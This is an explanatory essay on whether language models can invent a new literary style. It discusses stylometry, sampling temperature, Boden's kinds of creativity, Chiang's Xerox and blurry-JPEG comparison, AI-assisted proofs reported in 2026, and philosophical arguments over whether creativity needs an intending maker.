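# Can language models invent a literary style? Copying, imitation and the Xerox machine comparison

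## What a literary style is and how a language model writes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by choosing one piece after another, and people now use language models to write stories, poems and novels. People disagree about whether a language model can invent a literary style. Critics hold that it can only recombine and imitate the styles it learned from, as a Xerox machine can only copy the page on its glass. Others answer that if the text is new and good, it does not matter how it was produced.

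Computer scientists were debating a version of this question before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022, Brown and Jordanous asked in *Is style reproduction a computational creativity task?* whether making something "in the style of" somebody counts as creative, and concluded that it depends. They reasoned that if reproducing a style is like using a photocopier, it leaves no room for novelty. A writer of fan fiction has more room, because they borrow a manner and a setting but have to invent the rest.

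Some of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether a text is new, whether its style is new, and whether readers think it is good. If someone writes a sonnet in Shakespeare's style today, the text is new but the style is old, and the sonnet may well be bad.

### Style

A literary style is a recurring, recognisable way of writing that can carry over from one subject to another. It includes word choice, sentence form, voice and structure. A style may belong to one author or to a whole school or period, and it is often hard to say which. The two passages below, written as illustrations, use different styles to tell how a man misses the last bus and walks home in the rain.

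> The last bus went at ten past eleven. Daniel saw it go. He stood in the shelter for a while, and it rained, and then he walked. It was four miles. His shoes were wet by the bridge. When he got in, the kitchen light was on and there was nobody in the kitchen.

> It would be unjust to say that Daniel had missed the last bus, since he had reached the stop in excellent time to watch it leave; and if, in the four miles of rain that followed, he composed several letters to the bus company, each more dignified than the one before, it must be allowed that by the bridge, where the water got into his shoes, he had forgiven everybody but himself, and that he was almost sorry to find the light burning in an empty kitchen.

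Most readers could still tell these two ways of writing apart if the subject were a wedding or a tax inspection. The plain version has six sentences, joins its clauses with "and", and contains no judgement of Daniel. The ornate version is a single sentence full of concessions, and its narrator is amused at Daniel's expense. The small words also differ, with "that" occurring four times in the ornate version and never in the plain one. But the style can't be cleanly separated from the content. The ornate version has room for Daniel's thoughts, so it includes letters to the bus company that the plain version leaves out.

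### Measuring style with Burrows's Delta

Stylometry measures style by counting features of texts, and scholars use it mostly to work out who wrote a disputed book. One standard tool is Burrows's Delta, published by the literary scholar John Burrows in 2002. It compares how often two texts use the most common words, chiefly articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. Studies usually compare between 50 and 500 of these words, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). Researchers who sort texts by topic usually discard them, as *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) notes, but stylometry gives them priority. They carry little meaning, and authors use them without thinking. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, state the premise that each person's use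 of language has largely unconscious patterns that persist from one text to the next.

The calculation starts from each word's share of a text. Suppose that "the" makes up 6 per cent of the words in an average text of the collection, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A text in which "the" makes up 6.5 per cent lies one standard deviation above the average, so its standardised score, or z-score, for "the" is 1.0. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two texts' scores:

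Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

If three words have scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 in text A and 0.0, 0.5 and 0.2 in text B, the absolute differences are 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and their mean is about 0.67. Because the distance is a plain average, anyone can see how much each word contributes, and here the first two words account for all of it. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a word whose frequency hardly varies across the collection counts heavily when two texts differ on it.

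To attribute a text, a scholar computes its distance from each candidate author and picks the closest as the most likely author. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses Delta this way, after removing pronouns and any words that occur in too few of the texts. Pronouns can mislead, presumably because a first-person story uses "I" often no matter who wrote it.

Delta has two limits when used to identify new styles. It doesn't measure irony, imagery or plot, so two books could score close together and still differ in all three. It also measures distance only from the texts in the collection, so some author always comes out nearest, even if the true author is missing. A long distance from every author may indicate a new style, an author outside the collection, or gibberish.

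### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. The probabilities come from training, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token of existing texts and an algorithm adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. Most chatbots then go through preference training, which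 uses people's ratings of answers to shift the probabilities again.

How the program picks each word affects the prose a good deal. If it always takes the most likely word, the same opening always leads to the same text, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as generic and often repetitive. The common alternative is sampling, in which the program draws a word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Plain sampling occasionally picks an odd word that spoils the sentence, because the vocabulary contains so many odd words, even though each one is improbable.

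Temperature is a setting between these extremes. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the power at temperature 0.5 is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives the first column below. At temperature 2 the power is 1/2, so the program uses square roots instead.

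| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Middle word | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Least likely word | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Shanahan and Clarke (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, tried this on prose with GPT-4, a leading model of the time. Their imaginary novel follows Effie, a sixteenth-century woman who falls asleep and wakes in the twenty-first century. At temperature 0.9, GPT-4 produced orderly narrative, such as "a strange carriage with no horses thundered past". At 1.4, it produced "narrow fissures cradling gaps curtiding walls only inexplicably smooth". "Curtiding" is not an English word, but the researchers found that such coinages could be read as coherent and apt in context, though some of that sense must come from two attentive readers being willing to find it.

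A style repeatedly favours certain words and constructions over others. A high temperature does not create these preferences, because temperature leaves the ranking of words at each step unchanged (the table keeps the same order in every column) and changes only how strongly the program favours the higher-ranked ones. Further training can alter the ranking, and so can the text already on the page. Every word drawn becomes part of the context for the next, so if a prompt asks for a certain manner, or the program happens to begin one, the program can become more likely to continue in it. In Shanahan and Clarke's experiment, the prompt had already described the novel as a blend of John Banville's prose and Henry James's sensibility.

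Users of several recent commercial models cannot change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature as a parameter the model no longer supports. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message showing that only the default value of 1 is allowed.

### Why "can it?" is a question about probability

Softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, as Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show in deriving it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the context of the words before it:

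P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all positive, so it is positive too. Ignoring hardware rounding errors, the model therefore has some chance of producing any string its vocabulary can spell, including every masterpiece in a style nobody has thought of.

This is less impressive than it sounds, since the same is true of a machine that picks letters by rolling dice. If every word in a twenty-word sentence is as unlikely as the least likely of the three words in the table, the sentence's probability at temperature 1 is 0.1 to the power of 20, or one in a hundred billion billion. Temperature 2 makes the sentence about half a million times likelier, but it remains extremely unlikely, and a vast number of sentences that nobody would want become likelier too.

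In practice, many programs apply a cut-off before choosing a word. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the k most likely words, and "top-p" sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the word at 0.1 in the example drops to zero and the other two rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. Some strings then do become impossible, but only under that setting and after that prompt. A different prompt gives different probabilities and may make an excluded word the most likely one.

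Whether a language model can write in a new style is therefore a question of how likely it is to do so and who picks out the result. If one page in a thousand is in a striking new style, someone who reads all thousand will find it, but someone who asks for a single page almost certainly won't. A program that produced such pages half the time would be very different, even though both programs "can" write in a new style. Who deserves credit for the one page in a thousand depends partly on whether one looks for creativity in the text or in its maker.

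### Three kinds of creativity, and two kinds of new

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied much of the vocabulary for this discussion. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, an extract from her 2004 book *The Creative Mind*, she calls an idea or a made thing creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Psychological creativity requires an idea that is new to the person who has it, while historical creativity requires one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Her example of psychological creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's thought is original even though Shakespeare had it first.

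She also distinguishes three ways of arriving at an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the image of sleep and knitting does. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules, such as those of a branch of chemistry or a way of writing prose, and finds out what they allow. Somebody who writes a good new limerick is exploring. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes previously impossible things possible. The chemist August Kekulé did this when he proposed that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open strings.

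In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) admits that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however small, allows something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also considered combination the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program then had anything like an adult's stock of associations. Training on enormous amounts of text has since weakened that objection considerably.

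Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, applied the scheme to the chatbots of the time. They concluded that language models might combine and perhaps explore, but that the training methods then in use could not lead to transformation, since a model learns to follow the distribution of existing texts. They allowed that accidents or careful prompting could yield something highly novel. If a text that breaks the rules has a positive probability, the argument from training can show only that such a text is rare, not that it is impossible, and its rarity has to be measured. Their stronger point is that a model stays fixed once training ends and does not rewrite its own rules as it goes along. Still, a fixed model could in principle produce a page that breaks the rules of every existing school of writing, which is the change that matters for the history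 of literature.

### A working test for a new style

There is no established definition of a new literary style. The working test here is whether a way of writing is distinct from earlier ones, consistent across texts, imitable by others, and valued by some readers.

Distinctness is the easiest to achieve. Brown and Jordanous describe the Creative Adversarial Network, an image generator that researchers built in 2017 to make pictures that looked like art but belonged to none of the styles in its training set. Setting a language model's temperature high, so that it picks unlikely words more often, is enough to make its prose distinct.

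Consistency is harder, as Boden shows with Karl Sims's graphics program of 1991. The program showed a viewer twelve images at a time, and the viewer chose one or two to "breed" the next batch. It could splice whole image-making programs together or nest one inside another, so its pictures often looked nothing like their parents. Boden therefore doubted that it had made a new style, since "family resemblance is the essence of style" and the program could not sustain a resemblance. The sculptor William Latham allowed his own program only small changes, and he got images that he could not have imagined himself but that still looked like his work. In text, stylometry can check for consistency. Pronin and Kazartsev tested their measures on groups of seventy-five novels, three each by twenty-five authors, to see whether a clustering program would put each author's books together. One could test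 in the same way whether three stories on different subjects from one language model would be grouped together.

A style is imitable if another writer could learn it and produce a recognisable pastiche, meaning a text in the original author's style. A style can be imitable even if nobody has imitated it yet. A single odd page probably does not establish an imitable style, because an imitator could not tell from it which oddities to keep.

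The value condition is deliberately weak, since only some readers need to value the style. Boden observes that identifying creativity is never purely scientific, because value is part of the definition and societies decide what they value, often late. By her account, Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. A style that fails this condition today may meet it in thirty years, even if the texts stay the same.

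The test does not require intention or understanding, and people who think creativity needs a maker with both would add a fifth condition. A manner put together from old parts passes if the whole is distinct and the other conditions hold. The test does require novelty in Boden's historical sense, but no one can compare a page with everything ever written, so a manner judged "distinct from earlier ones" has been shown to differ only from those that somebody checked.

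## The Xerox machine comparison

In July 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The copy was clear, so it looked as trustworthy as the original. The best-known version of the Xerox comparison comes from an essay about ChatGPT that opened with this incident ten years later.

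### The 2013 scanning fault

The company turned to David Kriesel, a computer scientist. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, he recalls that the fault was noticeable because the copy gave an area of 14 square metres for a room much larger than its neighbour, which was about 22. He had switched off text recognition, so the machine was handling the page purely as a picture, not misreading digits.

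To save space, the software cut the picture into small patches and grouped the ones that looked alike. It stored one patch for each group and used it in place of every patch in the group when it rebuilt the page. This works well as long as all the patches in a group show the same character. But if the matching is too loose, a 6 can land in a group of 8s and come out as a crisp 8. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each patch and its stand-in and uses it to correct the page, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

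Kriesel tested this by printing a page of numbers in small type and scanning it. Many of the sixes turned into eights. They had the dent that an 8 has on its left side and a 6 lacks, so the machine must have pasted in whole eights from elsewhere. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85, which someone noticed only because the column was supposed to be in ascending order. One model of the machine made the same mistakes on every run, while another made different ones each time.

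The fault was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox released the first patches in August 2013. It was a scanner fault, and Xerox said ordinary photocopying was unaffected, according to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*.

### Chiang's essay on ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), compares language models to a Xerox machine. Its main idea is lossy compression, which saves more space than lossless compression by discarding detail. A program can restore a losslessly compressed file exactly, but a lossy one only approximately. JPEG, the common format for photographs, is usually lossy, and so was the format the Xerox machine used.

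Chiang asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet for ever and want to save all the text on the Web on a server with only a hundredth of the space needed. A lossy compression program could make the text fit by storing statistical regularities instead of the exact words. Readers could no longer look up an exact quotation, but they could still ask a question and get the gist. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this. The comparison also explains "hallucinations", the false but plausible statements that chatbots make. A program that restores text after losing 99 per cent of it has to make up much of it, and only someone with the original can tell which parts.

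He uses the same idea to explain why ChatGPT seems to understand things. A lossless ChatGPT would answer every question by quoting a web page, and people would think it slightly better than a search engine. The real ChatGPT rewords its material, as a student who understands a subject does, so people credit it with understanding too.

Chiang himself gives a good argument for the other side. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, so extreme compression may require understanding. His evidence that language models did not yet have this understanding was the arithmetic of GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. It usually added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to ten per cent with five-digit numbers, apparently because it didn't carry the 1.

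Towards the end, Chiang turns to writers. He allows that somebody might make a kind of art from ChatGPT's quirks, as "Xerox artists" have done with photocopiers. But he advises against starting from a machine's draft. Writers produce a lot of unoriginal work before they produce anything original, and the hours they spend on it teach them how prose conveys meaning. A writer's first draft is also a different thing from a model's, because it is "an original idea expressed poorly", and the writer's dissatisfaction with it guides the rewriting. This is sensible advice about how people learn to write. It takes for granted that the machine's draft is unoriginal, though, so it can't also be evidence that it is. (In 2024 he made a separate argument, about the number of choices a writer makes.)

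Most of the essay is about whether ChatGPT gets facts right, whether it could replace a search engine, and what it will do to the Web. Literary style comes up only in an example about a lost sock. It is not clear who first applied the comparison to style. A year before the essay, Brown and Jordanous raised the related question of whether systems that work "in the style of" somebody rank below creative systems that develop new styles. A later forum post, *LLMs and Literature*, defends a paragraph by a language model as "not a bland copy of a copy of a copy", which suggests that the writer had heard that criticism.

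When people call a language model a Xerox machine, they may mean that it copies text, that it stores a blurred version of text, or that it can copy writing styles but not invent one. Chiang meant the second. Only the third claim bears on literary style, and it could be true even if the other two were false.

### Copying text

If a language model worked like a Xerox machine, every passage it wrote would be a copy of an existing one, and some passages are copies. In *ChatGPT, Author of The Quixote*, Bowne-Anderson (2024) got ChatGPT to reproduce large chunks of *Pride and Prejudice*. McCoy et al. (2023) traced some passages written by older models back to their training text, and a few of these were more than a thousand words long.

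It is odd that this can happen, because a language model doesn't keep the pages it learned from. A search engine looks things up in a database, but a language model, as *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains, can use only its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Bowne-Anderson compares this to a painting torn into a thousand pieces and rearranged as a mosaic. The painting is gone unless you know how to put the pieces back, and certain prompts act as instructions for doing so.

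A model needs originals during training, whereas a copier needs one on the glass for every copy. This difference matters in Chiang's example, where he imagines asking ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. He gives a sample in which "it becomes necessary for one to separate his garments from their mates". The Declaration contains nothing about laundry, so there was no original passage for a machine to copy.

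A copier produces one output for each original. Kriesel's less predictable machine produced several, but only by rearranging patches from the same page. A language model can apply one author's manner to any number of subjects the author never wrote about. Some of its sentences will still be copies, and a reader who doesn't know the source can't easily tell which.

### Storing a blurred version

Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, called Chiang's comparison "brilliant" on the day it appeared. Several computer scientists either thought it was wrong or accepted it but drew the opposite conclusion.

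A week after the essay, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offered orange juice as a better comparison. A JPEG program tries to recreate one particular picture. ChatGPT has no need to recreate the Wikipedia article on a subject, because many other articles would explain the subject just as well. Training removes whatever was accidental about the article that happens to exist, as a factory removes water from juice, and sampling adds fresh randomness later. The post expresses this with a formula from the theory of compression:

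|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

Here x is the article and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints it exactly. The program p, of length |p|, describes a set of m articles that would have done as well. The base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which article in the set is x. If there are 1,024 such articles, picking one out takes ten bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A lossless program stores p and those ten bits. An ideal ChatGPT would store only p and fill in ten random bits when someone asks for an article, so it would print the original once in 1,024 tries on average and otherwise print something nobody had written.

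One reader replied that this depends on what counts as the original picture. If the picture is the knowledge in the training data rather than the exact words, then ChatGPT does try to recreate it and often gets it wrong. That is a fair defence of Chiang, who was writing about knowledge. For literature, the orange juice comparison explains how a model can write new texts, but not how it could invent a new style. If the set is everything Henry James might have written, any text drawn from it will be in James's style. A new style would be a different set that contains none of the training texts, and it isn't clear how a model would find a description of that set.

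Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, agrees that training a language model is lossy compression but does not think the loss is a defect. He compares the probability distribution of the original texts with that of the trained model's output. Where the two differ, the model may have lost something common in the originals, or it may give a high probability to something that never occurred in them. Nobody wants the second kind of difference in a photograph, where it would show something that was never in front of the camera, but it allows a language model to write a good sentence that it has never seen.

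Chiang's defenders can answer that it also allows the model to invent a court case, and Cho does call it "hallucination". So whether the mismatch is a fault depends on what the text is for. Giving all three rooms as 14.13 square metres is an error in a floor plan, which has to match a real house, but the same detail may be the best thing in a story. Bowne-Anderson similarly writes that an error is a bug in a copier, while a language model produces its errors and its successes in the same way. In 2024 he still thought that nobody had shown such a model creating anything particularly novel.

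The blogger Domenic prefers to call a language model a simulator. In his view, ChatGPT is one character that the model simulates, a bland and long-winded assistant, and a different prompt produces a different character. When asked to play a college algebra teacher, the model could solve word problems that the assistant got wrong. He also thinks it is a mistake to describe a system by its training goal. Evolution selected people for leaving offspring, but that poorly describes what they are doing when they talk. Someone who shares Chiang's doubts could reply that simulating existing writers is still imitation. But you can also prompt a language model, unlike a photocopier, to simulate a writer who never existed.

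Chiang wrote that the comparison would no longer apply if models began to write text good enough to train new models on. Photocopies of photocopies get worse each time, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep machine-written text out of GPT-4's training data. Within months, researchers at Microsoft had trained a small model called phi-1 partly on textbooks that GPT-3.5 had written. Phi-1 did well, but its job was writing computer code, and a textbook can teach programming well even if its prose is dull.

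### Copying manners

Many critics would accept that a language model writes new sentences but deny that it can write in a new way. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which compares models with children, describes language models as "imitation engines" and says GPT-3 copies particular styles of writing almost perfectly. Clabault, who writes a newsletter, thinks a model that works only with existing text could never make a contribution like that of Jack Kerouac, who brought the speed of bebop and the restlessness of his generation into prose. The critic Adam Kirsch argues, in an *Atlantic* essay that Currier (2026) excerpts, that people can find new ways of using language because they can appeal to something more basic than language, their experience of reality.

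There is good evidence that language models pick up an author's manner as well as wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned (trained further) on a small, special collection of texts, their output scored close to the maximum for resemblance to the author in narrative voice, characters, plot and invented world. In *Why AI Will Never Write Good Literature*, Moller describes a related finding from a 2025 paper that Moller co-wrote. A language model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space. Passages by the same author tend to lie near one another, even when they are short. The model therefore has some representation of manner as distinct from topic, which would help to explain the sock.

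The harder part of the claim is that a model can't go beyond the styles it has learned. Chiang calls what ChatGPT does with the sock "interpolation", which means filling a gap by looking at what lies on either side of it. For example, if one author has a standardised stylometric score of 1.0 for the word "the" and another has −0.5, an equal blend of the two scores 0.25. Every other blend also falls between the two scores, so no blend can score 2.0.

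*Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, a forum post by someone who mostly rejects the claim, gives its best version of this argument. It treats every text as a point in a space with many dimensions. Blending the training texts in all possible proportions produces a region called their convex hull. A model that only interpolates can reach new knowledge and great tragedies if they lie inside the hull, but not otherwise. But training also determines the space itself, the post notes, so a point outside one model's hull may be inside another's.

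With many dimensions, though, a new text can very easily fall outside the hull. If it has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the range of earlier texts on any one feature, and the features are independent, its chance of doing so on all of a hundred features is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The hull fits inside those ranges, so the chance of falling within it is even lower. Real features of prose are not independent, so the true figure would be different, but an ordinary new shopping list may well lie outside the hull of all earlier shopping lists. In the discussion under the post, its author cites a finding by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that most machine-learning systems work outside the hull. If so, "it only interpolates" is false in the strict sense. But because getting outside the hull is so easy, it is weak evidence that anyone would recognise the result as a style.

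*LLMs and Literature* describes a more practical test. Its author asked a language model for the opening of a story in which a vacuum cleaner gains consciousness, written in a blend of the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft. The resulting paragraph begins with "a noise too trivial to earn a place in memory" and later compares the vacuum cleaner's first thought to a pale worm. The author argued that, whether or not the paragraph is good, it is far from the average of existing stories.

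A reader of *LLMs and Literature* called the text a bland pastiche of the three writers, full of clichés. According to this reader, a long and ingenious prompt can make a model seem interesting for a passage a few times the length of the prompt, and then the originality runs out. This impression lasts longer for people who have never read the three writers. As with the floor plan, only someone who knows the originals can see what has gone wrong.

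The reader has seen only one paragraph, but the complaint is useful because it can be tested. Someone could give a model a short prompt that names no authors, let it write a hundred pages, and see whether a style appears and lasts. A single paragraph about a vacuum cleaner can't show whether that would happen, and the request may be the most original thing about this one, since a person chose the three authors. O'Reilly's *AI and Creativity* is blunter about imitation in general. It says that a model can or soon will write a new Keats ode, but that nobody needs one, even though Keats left so few poems, and it calls imitation "a party trick".

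### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Some critics go further and hold that language models can't produce anything new at all. Weinreich (2026), in *The Death of the Novum*, wrote on 27 November that AI is not capable of "coming up with new ideas". This was already false. In October, an OpenAI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes in the worst case to find out whether a logical formula can be true (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859, so there was none in the training data to copy or blur. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that Alpöge guided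 the work for months and that the result may not be very innovative technically. Alpöge's guidance affects how much credit Claude deserves, but not whether the proof is new. As for new ideas, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had told Scientific American in August that an earlier paper by Claude, on prime numbers, seemed to provide the "new real idea" that its problem needed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also one of two examples that *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* gave of things that might lie outside the hull, along with a tragedy as moving as Shakespeare's.

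The second is harder to confirm than a proof, because a proof can be checked. Alpöge's is written in Lean, a language in which a computer tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code passed. None of this required anyone to understand the proof or like it.

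No program can check a new literary style the way Lean checks a proof. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis without being able to prove it, but before Kerouac nobody could have stated what his prose had to achieve. Stylometry can't do the checking, because gibberish also scores far from every known author. The lack of a checker also makes a new style harder to find. A computer can pick out the one correct proof among a thousand attempts overnight, but a person has to read all of a thousand pages of prose to pick one out, and the next reader may pick a different page.

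Even in mathematics, the checker settled only whether the proof was valid. People still argue about what such results are worth, as they often do about novels. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained of a "new value system" that puts technical validity above clarity and understanding. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 60,000 pages long and that many mathematicians doubt such proofs are useful. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a similar problem. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm just tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

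The proofs also don't affect Kirsch's argument about experience. Proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't require experience of the world, so a critic can accept every proof and still think that a new way of writing has to come from a life. Chiang held a similar view. He could imagine an AI that wrote good prose from its own experience of the world, but he thought it was too far off to predict.

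## Whether a new text is enough or invention needs an inventor

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creativity takes more than producing new and valuable things. His example is an oyster, which can make a new and beautiful pearl, though hardly anyone would call it creative. Brainard quotes this example in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* and asks whether language models have what the oyster lacks. If they don't, a model could write a new and good text, perhaps even in a new style, without being creative.

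### Two arguments about creativity

The product view holds that a text's novelty and value are enough to make it creative, however it came about. The argument for it goes like this, with the conclusion in the last line:

1. A text is creative if it is new and valuable.
2. Readers can judge whether a text is new and valuable without knowing how it came about.
3. Some texts by language models are new and valuable.
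4. Therefore, some texts by language models are creative.

The first premise matches what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), people often credit Kant with anticipating it, because he wanted works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, since "there can be original nonsense". For the second premise, *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who says that judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from. If they find it new for its field and suited to its task, in her view, everyone else should accept their verdict.

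The maker view holds that creativity also needs something in the maker, such as intention, understanding or curiosity. A common argument for it starts from praise:

1. To call something creative is to praise its maker.
2. Makers deserve praise only for what they make intentionally.
3. A language model has no intentions.
4. Therefore, nothing that a language model makes by itself is creative, however new and good it is.

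Paul and Stokes (2018), in *Attributing Creativity*, add that anyone who calls a product creative is also judging how it came about, even if they didn't see it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an arrangement of stones on a beach. Someone who thinks a person arranged the stones may call the result creative. If they then learn that wind and waves moved the stones, they can still enjoy the pattern, but they have to stop calling it creative.

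In another of Gaut's examples, someone walking through a studio knocks over some paint, and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture. A language model isn't much like that, because a chatbot that answers a request for a sonnet with a sonnet doesn't do so by accident. Brainard accepts this, but she points out that something can be neither accidental nor intentional. Her houseplants, for example, grow towards the window neither by accident nor by intention. The oyster is therefore a better comparison for a language model than the spilled paint.

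### Denialists and accommodationists

Pearson and colleagues divide theorists into "denialists", who say AI can't be creative, and "accommodationists", who say it can, if necessary under a revised definition of creativity. Their denialists include Gaut, Brainard, Paul and Stokes, and the psychologist Mark Runco, who calls what AI does "pseudo-creativity". Most denialists base their argument on intentional agency, which means acting on goals one consciously has in mind.

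Denialists have to explain why so many people call AI creative. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy has suggested that people imagine intentions behind computer code they don't understand. Some probably do, but several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions.

Another explanation is that the intentions belong to the people who program and prompt the machine. Brainard quotes Allison Parrish, a poet who writes programs that generate verse. Parrish publishes the poems under her own name alone, just as nobody says that a Jackson Pollock painting is by Pollock "and a paint can". Pearson and colleagues object that neither programmers nor users can foresee what a large model will produce. But as Gaut himself holds, a creative person can't know in advance exactly what they will make and how. So Parrish can be surprised by one of her poems and still be its author.

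Amabile takes the simplest accommodationist position, judging creativity only by the product. Others still require intention, but more loosely, so that a system needs a goal but not consciousness. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, are willing to call even evolution creative. They consider the objection that evolution leaves "nowhere to pin medals of praise", which would make the inventor of Velcro creative but not the process that produced the frills of horned dinosaurs.

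The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan replaces intention with what he calls tuning. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and this is no accident even though a guitar has no intentions. He thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that Neil Young's experiences and genes have tuned him to write songs that can come to him without a conscious plan.

Pearson and colleagues consider tuning too weak a requirement, because one good result may be a fluke, and a well-tuned machine might produce the same picture forever. In their account, calling something creative means inferring that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Intentions are good evidence of this ability, but so are repeated success, sensible responses to criticism, and knowing that somebody designed the system for the task. They would call a black box creative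 if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it couldn't explain any of them. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but she planned it carefully and solved many small problems in writing it, so we can infer that she could have written another good one.

This account suits questions of style because it considers how often something happens. A program that writes a page in a striking new style once in a thousand attempts may just be lucky, while one that does it half the time has an ability. The account sets no threshold between the two. It also leaves the oyster case unresolved, since an oyster may make several new pearls and doesn't make them at random. Pearson and colleagues in effect reject Gaut's intuition, because they accept that natural systems can count as creative, though they think our sense of that creativity is weaker than with people.

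Their main reason for revising the definition is that usage has changed. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of books and in a collection of online news, using data up to 2022, and found a recent rise in both. This evidence is thin because, as they admit, someone may use the phrase to deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean software for people who do creative work. But Gaut's example depends on usage too, and it would lose its force if people began to call oysters creative.

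### Brainard's argument from curiosity

Brainard imagines two carpenters who each build a dollhouse. One borrows a book of plans from the library, chooses an ornate design and follows every step. The other has only a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Brainard says that only the second carpenter is creative, although both dollhouses are beautiful and interesting.

Brainard infers that being creative always involves finding something out, because the carpenter with the book had nothing left to discover. Being creative also requires agency. She thinks it would be very surprising if these two requirements were unrelated, so a creative person must use their agency to find something out. The motive to find things out is curiosity. A language model may learn in some sense, but it doesn't matter to the model whether it learns anything, so it isn't curious. She concludes that "AI can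 create, but it cannot be creative."

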